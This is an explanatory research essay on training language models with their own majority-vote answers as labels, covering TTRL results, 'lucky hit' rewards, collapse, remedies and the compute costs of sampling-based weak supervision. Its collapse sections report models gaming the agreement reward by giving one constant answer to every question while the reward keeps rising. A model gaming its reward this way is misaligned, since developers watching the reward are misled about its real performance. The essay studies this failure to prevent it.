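When one model is both supervisor and student, rather than learning from a separate supervisor whose answers stay the same, training changes the answers that produce the labels. The model's reward can then rise because it solves more problems or only because its answers agree with each other more often.

### The procedure

These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each training step has four parts:

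1. Sample. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch.
2. Vote. The most frequent answer to each question becomes its label.
3. Reward. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. Update. Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely.

The next step begins with the updated model, so the labels can change too.

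Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named the method test-time reinforcement learning because they trained each model on a test's own questions, without the answers, and then measured its accuracy on the same questions. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The percentage of correct answers before and after training was:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
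|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AMC is another mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH. The gains were smallest on GPQA, whose questions have only four answer options. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the largest gain on that test is about eight questions. Training on one test also improved accuracy on the others, so the model had not merely memorized answers.

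Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of those at medium difficulty, and its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, with responses averaging 624 tokens. Since the untrained model did worse on easier problems, it probably knew more mathematics than its score indicated.

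### Correct rewards from a wrong label

On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority labels were right at first, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still produces the right reward, which happens for every wrong answer that differs from the label.

Suppose ten samples contain a wrong majority answer four times, the true answer once and five other wrong answers:

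| Answer | Samples | Reward from majority label | Reward from true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| True answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the ten rewards are correct. In general, if the wrong majority answer has a share m of the samples and the true answer a share t, then

share of correct rewards = 1 − m − t

The share of correct rewards is high when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. On AIME, the most frequent answer initially made up only 16.6% of the samples. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, every reward is wrong.

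Correct rewards for individual answers don't necessarily teach the model the right answer, because the update depends on how each reward compares with the average. In the example, four of the ten answers get a reward of 1 for matching the wrong majority answer, so the average is 0.4. Those four are 0.6 above the average and the other six are 0.4 below it, so training discourages the true answer as much as the five other wrong ones. With the true label, the average would be 0.1 and the true answer would be 0.9 above it. Rewarding none of the ten answers would be correct for nine of them, but the model would learn nothing because every reward would equal the average.

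### What repetition does to one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what happens to a single question over many rounds. If the majority answer has probability p, the best possible response to the reward would raise it to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. With β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer from the example would rise from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds, while that of the true answer would fall from 0.10 to about 0.01. A real training step makes only part of the change calculated for each round. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is correct, if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*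 (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

This calculation cannot explain why TTRL's majority answers improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the majority of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% afterward. They argue that a question's majority answer improves because of training on other questions. Each training step combines many questions into one change to the model's weights, and in their measurements a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers.

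The effect of the errors in a batch then depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. The sum of 100 errors of equal size is only about 10 times as large as one of them if they push in unrelated directions, but 100 times as large if they all push the same way. The useful part of the update also adds up across questions, so in a large batch it outweighs unrelated errors but not shared ones.

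Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses by a small Qwen3 model. They compared the direction of each update with that of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, though estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance:

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Similarity to the true update |
|---|---|---|
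| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, same share flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards by length meant rejecting the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones. When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed a rule nearly destroyed it. This agrees with what Burns and colleagues found with simulated supervisors.

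Despite the close match in direction, training on true labels improved accuracy more than training on majority labels. Before training, the majority of 64 answers from a larger Qwen3 model was right on 74.7% of MATH-500. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with majority labels and 84.5% with true labels. The runs were too short to show what happens when the model's errors become more alike.

### From early gains to collapse

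Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer on each of three sets of problems and measured accuracy on competition problems outside those sets. Accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with each training set.

On 12,000 MATH problems and 919 older AIME problems, the model did about as well as one trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as fast as with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the final accuracy with true answers, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer 1. Training on MATH also collapsed after more than two passes through the problems.

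The reward for agreement rose sharply just as accuracy fell, so a developer watching only agreement would have thought training was going well. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself and earns the highest possible reward. Its errors also all favor the same answer, so they don't cancel across a batch.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained on majority answers correctly found m = 109 and n = 33 and wrote that their sum was 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The model could still do the calculation, but training had taught it not to use the result in its final answer.

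Later studies found the same pattern. He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, varying four training settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings ended in collapse after about 1,000 steps. The timing depended heavily on the model. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1-8B was receiving almost no correct rewards by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the same point by step 200. For a Qwen model already trained on written-out reasoning, over 80% of the rewards were correct throughout.

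Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority rewards produced lasting gains only in Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed toward a single output after 500 steps.

### How far remedies delay the collapse

Some remedies keep the labels from following the model's latest answers. Others limit what the model trains on or when training ends:

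| Remedy | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy on checked questions peaks | Shafayat and colleagues | Keeps the peak but ends training |
| Take all labels from the model before training | Shafayat and colleagues | Training stayed stable |
| Use only the easiest third of DAPO | Shafayat and colleagues | No collapse in three passes |
| Use 32 or 128 questions | He and colleagues | No collapse in 600 steps |
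| Take labels from reworded questions | Zhang and colleagues | Stable on MATH, collapse on DAPO |
| Take labels from a slowly updated copy | Zhang and colleagues | Stable on MATH and DAPO |

Stopping at the peak requires a few true answers. In the DAPO experiment, true answers for 1% of the problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

A developer can use vote share to choose the easiest questions without knowing the true answers. A model trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen this way, did about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. Agreement among its answers quickly reached about 90%, so further agreement could add little reward. Shafayat and colleagues warn that the model might still collapse with longer training.

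Using fewer questions seems to work for a different reason. He et al. suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few questions without changing how it answers others. They trained a model on 32 questions chosen because nearly all its majority answers to them were wrong. The model gave those wrong answers more consistently, but its accuracy on other tests improved. With 512 or more questions, training on majority labels consistently failed.

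To use rewording, Zhang and colleagues had a larger model rephrase every question. The majority answer to each version then served as the label for the other. This makes it harder to earn a reward for an answer that depends on the wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything still gets full reward. Their other method takes the labels from a copy of the model whose weights follow the student's slowly. For Qwen3-4B trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

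| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 |
| The model's own majority | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Majority on reworded questions | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Slowly updated copy | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |
| True answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |

The evidence on fixed labels is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the original model worked about as well as continually updated ones. When Zhang and colleagues stopped updating the copy that produced labels for the larger Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 94.0% to 88.4% on GSM8K. Fixed labels prevent the model from raising its reward by changing the labels, but they can't improve as the model does.

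Some remedies use outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool so that a popular wrong answer doesn't automatically become the label. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be consistent, but recommend combining this with true data or rewards to prevent trivial solutions.

### A separate, frozen supervisor

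The collapse toward one answer depends on the student being able to change the labels, which it can't do if the supervisor is frozen. If 2% of the supervisor's labels are 1, a student that always answers 1 earns a reward on 2% of the questions, compared with 100% when the labels are the majority vote of its own answers. The incentive to repeat one answer is stronger if the supervisor's labels are unbalanced. If a supervisor answers "yes" to 80% of yes-or-no questions, a student can earn 80% of the reward by always answering "yes" without reading the questions.

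The risk returns if the developer later adds labels from the student or updates the supervisor to imitate it. The student also has some influence if a frozen supervisor judges its responses instead of writing answers itself, because the student can learn to write responses that the supervisor rates highly. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, a reward based only on response length pushed the model away from the true update, with a similarity of −0.42.

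A wrong label from a weak supervisor can still produce the correct reward (a "lucky hit"), but only if the student is trained by reinforcement learning and its wrong answer differs from the supervisor's. In the usual weak-to-strong setup, the student is trained directly on the supervisor's labels, so it learns the wrong answer when a label is wrong.

The difference between scattered and patterned errors does carry over, because it depends on the labels, not their source. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models did worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with true ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong labels. Freezing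 the supervisor therefore doesn't protect the student from the supervisor's stable errors.

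## The cost in inference compute

Asking a question ten times doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much as asking it once. Suppose a developer has N questions with prompts of P tokens, and the supervisor writes K answers of A tokens to each. If the server processes each prompt once and reuses the result for every sample, the number of tokens is

N(P + KA)

Rewording or reordering gives every answer a prompt of its own, so the number rises to

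NK(P + A)

With 10,000 questions, 200 prompt tokens and 300 answer tokens, the totals are:

| Way of asking | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Ten samples of one prompt | 2 million | 30 million | 32 million |
| Ten prompt variants | 20 million | 30 million | 50 million |

A program can shuffle options or examples without using any tokens, but a model has to write paraphrases. If one request produces all ten, as in SPUQ, the model reads 200 tokens and writes about 2,000 per question, which adds 22 million tokens over 10,000 questions. Checking each paraphrase against the original means reading both, which adds another 40 million, so writing and checking the paraphrases uses more tokens than answering the questions.

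The totals somewhat overstate the difference between sampling and rewording, because a model processes a prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. The relative difference also shrinks when answers are long. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, ten samples take 202 million tokens and ten prompt variants take 220 million.

### Comparing the answers

Semantic entropy also requires entailment tests, two for each comparison. If all M answers agree, each answer after the first is compared with a single group, which takes 2(M − 1) tests. If they all differ, each new answer is compared with every earlier one, which takes up to M(M − 1) tests. Ten answers per question therefore require 18 to 90 tests, or 180,000 to 900,000 for 10,000 questions.

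These tests take little compute if a small model performs them. Zollo and colleagues measured about half a millisecond per pair of tests on one A100, a data-center chip, so 900,000 tests would take less than four minutes. They estimate that a pair takes 19 billion arithmetic operations, and that a language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If reading a token takes as many operations as writing one, the tests add at most 22% to the compute for ten samples from a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters, and about 1% for one with 14 billion.

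Using a chat model as the judge takes much more compute. If each test takes 100 tokens, 900,000 tests use 90 million tokens, almost three times as many as the sampling. Checking only how many of ten further answers match a fixed label takes 20 tests per question, however much the answers vary.

### What extra samples buy

If the supervisor gives an answer with probability p, the share of K samples with that answer has a standard error of

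√(p(1 − p)/K)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the expected squared difference between this share and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) has two parts:

p(1 − p)/K + (p − truth)²

More samples reduce only the first part. For an answer with p = 0.8, the results are:

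| Samples | Standard error | Squared error if the answer is right | Squared error if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.072 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.056 | 0.656 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.043 | 0.643 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.040 | 0.640 |

Going from ten samples to fifty makes the agreement score more than twice as precise, but hardly changes its squared error when the supervisor's most common answer is wrong.

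### Where the gains level off

SPUQ's gains leveled off at about five changed prompts. Newer results for reasoning models show agreement still improving at eight samples, though more slowly. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They also asked the models to state their confidence with each answer. The average AUROC was:

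| Score | Answers | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

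Combining agreement between two answers with stated confidence gave a better ranking than scoring eight answers by either method alone. This is probably partly because two answers can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. The exact weights given to agreement and confidence hardly mattered, so a developer wouldn't need true answers to choose them.

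It's unclear whether a weak supervisor would benefit as much. Stated confidence ranked answers less well in the tests by Zollo and colleagues, which included smaller models and used questions without answer options.

Longer reasoning can also make agreement a less efficient signal. Del and colleagues compared brief and long reasoning in the model gpt-oss-20b at the same token budget, and agreement ranked answers much better with brief reasoning.

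### Stopping when the answers agree

Many questions don't need the full number of samples. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, an early method for stopping sampling sooner.

1. Sample. The supervisor gives one more answer.
2. Count. A program counts the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
3. Test the lead. The program computes the probability that the supervisor really favors the leader over the runner-up, assuming that all splits between the two were equally likely beforehand.
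4. Stop or continue. Sampling ends when this probability exceeds 0.95 or the number of samples reaches a limit, usually 40.

The probability in the third step equals the chance of getting at most v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. When the vote is four to none, it is 31/32, or about 0.97, so four matching answers are enough to stop. If the runner-up has one vote, the leader needs six votes to stop, and if the runner-up has two, the leader needs eight.

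Across 17 datasets and three models, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. With GPT-3.5, it needed an average of 10.0 samples instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. With the weaker Vicuna-13B, it needed 21.7 samples. The method may therefore save less compute with a weak supervisor, whose answers disagree more often.

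Ding simulated a similar rule on the samples from the 2026 audit. Stopping at a consensus used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer. Either way, 60.3% of the majority answers were wrong, so the extra samples had not made the labels more accurate overall. The reduction in samples reached 82% for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned first.

These rules preserve the choice of answer but make the vote share less informative. If the supervisor gives its favorite answer with probability 0.8, the first four samples all match that answer 41% of the time, while ten samples do so only 11% of the time. Stopping after four matching answers therefore gives many such questions a perfect vote share. Questions with stable errors also reach four matching answers quickly, so the rule draws the fewest samples for them.

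A developer who filters with a fixed threshold can stop sampling early without changing which labels are kept. If the threshold is nine of ten votes, sampling can stop once no answer can reach nine. A supervisor that guesses at random among four options would then need about four samples per question instead of ten. The savings are largest on inconsistent questions, unlike those from Adaptive-Consistency, which are largest on consistent ones.

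Other methods change when the program checks for agreement or how it divides the samples:

- Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, from *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. The supervisor can write each batch in parallel.
- BlendASC, which *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes, shares one budget across many questions and gives more samples to the uncertain ones. This suits labeling, where the developer has all the questions in advance, but a strict filter may discard many of those labels anyway.
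- Some newer rules, which *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews, offer a statistical guarantee that remains valid even though the program checks after every sample. The guarantee is about which answer the supervisor favors, not which is correct.

A developer can also get more information from each sample. Zhou and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the distinct responses that lead to each answer, and discard answers whose total is very low. On four sets of math problems, the method matched the accuracy of self-consistency with at most half the samples, but it requires access to token probabilities.

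*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) combines a better way to estimate semantic entropy from few samples with a rule that draws more samples for harder questions. The combination needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC.

### Predicting agreement from one answer

A predictor of agreement trained on repeated samples for some questions can then work from a single answer to each of the others. The predictor in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes as input the model's hidden state, which is the activations at one layer for one token.

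1. Record. The model answers each training question once, always taking the most probable token, and a program saves the hidden state near the end of the answer.
2. Sample. The model answers the question ten more times at temperature 1, and a program computes the semantic entropy.
3. Divide. A cutoff separates the questions into high and low entropy.
4. Train. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, learns to predict the entropy group from the hidden state.
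5. Apply. For a new question, the model writes one answer and the probe estimates the chance that its entropy is high.

If a developer trains the probe on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, the supervisor writes 20,000 answers in total. Scoring every question by sampling would take 110,000 answers.

The probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The task may have been easy in some cases. One set of biomedical questions mixed yes-or-no questions with others, and yes-or-no questions tend to have lower entropy because they allow fewer answers. A probe can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly worse results.

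The entropy probes were less accurate than sampling at identifying wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues also compared them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. The two performed about equally on familiar datasets, but the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher on new ones. This is encouraging for weak labels because training the entropy probes requires no true answers.

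Zollo and colleagues reduce the compute needed for training as well. Their method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), needs only two answers per training question.

1. Collect pairs. The model answers each of 400 questions twice, and a program records only whether the two answers agree.
2. Learn a score. On half of the questions, a classifier learns to predict agreement from the hidden state at the end of the first answer.
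3. Calibrate. On the other half, a program sorts the questions by this score and merges neighbors until the rate of agreement never falls as the score rises. Each score then corresponds to a rate.
4. Apply. A new question needs one answer, and its confidence is the rate for its score.

One pair is weak evidence of a single question's self-consistency, but the agreement rate over many pairs is a useful estimate of the average across questions. If 40 of 50 pairs with similar scores agree, the average self-consistency of those questions is about 0.8.

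The averages over 36 combinations of model and test were:

| Method | Answers for training | Answers per new question | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASC, two answers per question | 800 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.083 |
| BASC, five per question for the classifier | 1,400 | 1 | 0.708 | 0.084 |
| BASC, token probabilities as the score | 800 | 1 | 0.647 | 0.069 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0 | 101 | 0.836 | 0.090 |

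BASC matched the calibration of 100 samples with about 1% of the compute per question, but its ranking was much worse. It is therefore more useful for estimating what share of the labels are correct than for choosing which ones to keep. On new kinds of data, the calibration error of the two-answer version rose to 0.110.

Both predictors learn to imitate agreement, so they will tend to give stable errors high confidence, just as sampling does.

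### More questions or a larger supervisor

The 32 million tokens used to sample 10,000 questions ten times are also enough for one answer to each of 64,000 questions. More questions help most when the student has seen few labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on two-way classification rose from 60% to 70% when the budget grew from about 170 weak labels to 650. Later gains came increasingly from true labels. The experiment did not include repeated sampling, so it doesn't show when a second answer helps more than a new question. Training on 64,000 questions instead of 10,000 also takes 6.4 times as much compute.

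A larger supervisor can be a better use of compute than more samples from a smaller one. In experiments by Zollo and colleagues on three sets of factual questions, one answer from Qwen3-1.7B took about as much computation as six from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model answered 44% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 28%, so voting would have to raise the smaller model's accuracy by 16 points to match the larger model's.

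A larger model isn't always more accurate, however. In another simulation, Ding sent questions with low agreement to a more expensive model. The majority answers were right at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% when the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini answered everything and 33% when the full GPT-4.1 did. Weak-to-strong research is also meant to imitate a situation in which a better supervisor may not exist.

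### A second supervisor or a few true labels

Running a second supervisor of similar size takes about as much compute as drawing a second sample, and it can expose some stable errors. However, filtering by agreement between two supervisors had mixed results in the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues. Their learned filter needs some true answers for training, but it adds almost no compute to labeling because it uses activations the supervisor already computes.

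The best evidence on buying true labels comes from Mallen and Belrose, who assumed that a true label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. They trained the student first on weak labels and then on true ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
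| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels worked best on a small budget, true labels on a large one, and a mix of the two in between. With a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the researchers bought true labels for the questions where the student model's predictions were least certain after it had trained on the weak labels.

At these prices, ten answers from the supervisor cost as much as one true label, so repeated sampling would be hard to justify. Sampling is much more attractive if an expert's label costs thousands of times as much as a model's answer. But a stronger student may need fewer true labels. On MMLU questions, 256 true labels were enough to bring out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter model.

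One can also use true labels to improve the score instead of training the student on them. When Zollo and colleagues trained their predictor on whether 400 answers were correct, instead of whether pairs of answers agreed, AUROC rose from 0.685 to 0.732 and calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.051.

### Small models and people

Sampling from a small supervisor can take much less compute than training the student. As a rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text with the same model. Training a 14-billion-parameter student for one pass over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would then take about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Drawing ten samples per question from a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor takes about 9% of that, but drawing them from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor takes more than the training does.

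Human answers take far longer to collect than model samples. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 10,000 questions, one round takes 333 hours and ten rounds take 3,333. In the guessing experiments, a second answer from the same person was also worth less than an answer from another person.

BASC could in principle reduce the inference compute needed, because it requires second answers to only a few hundred questions. One version replaces the supervisor's hidden states with a separate model's embedding of the question and answer text. When the classifier used five answers per question, this version's AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.708 for the regular version. But Zollo and colleagues tested it only on language models, which don't remember their first answer when they give the second.
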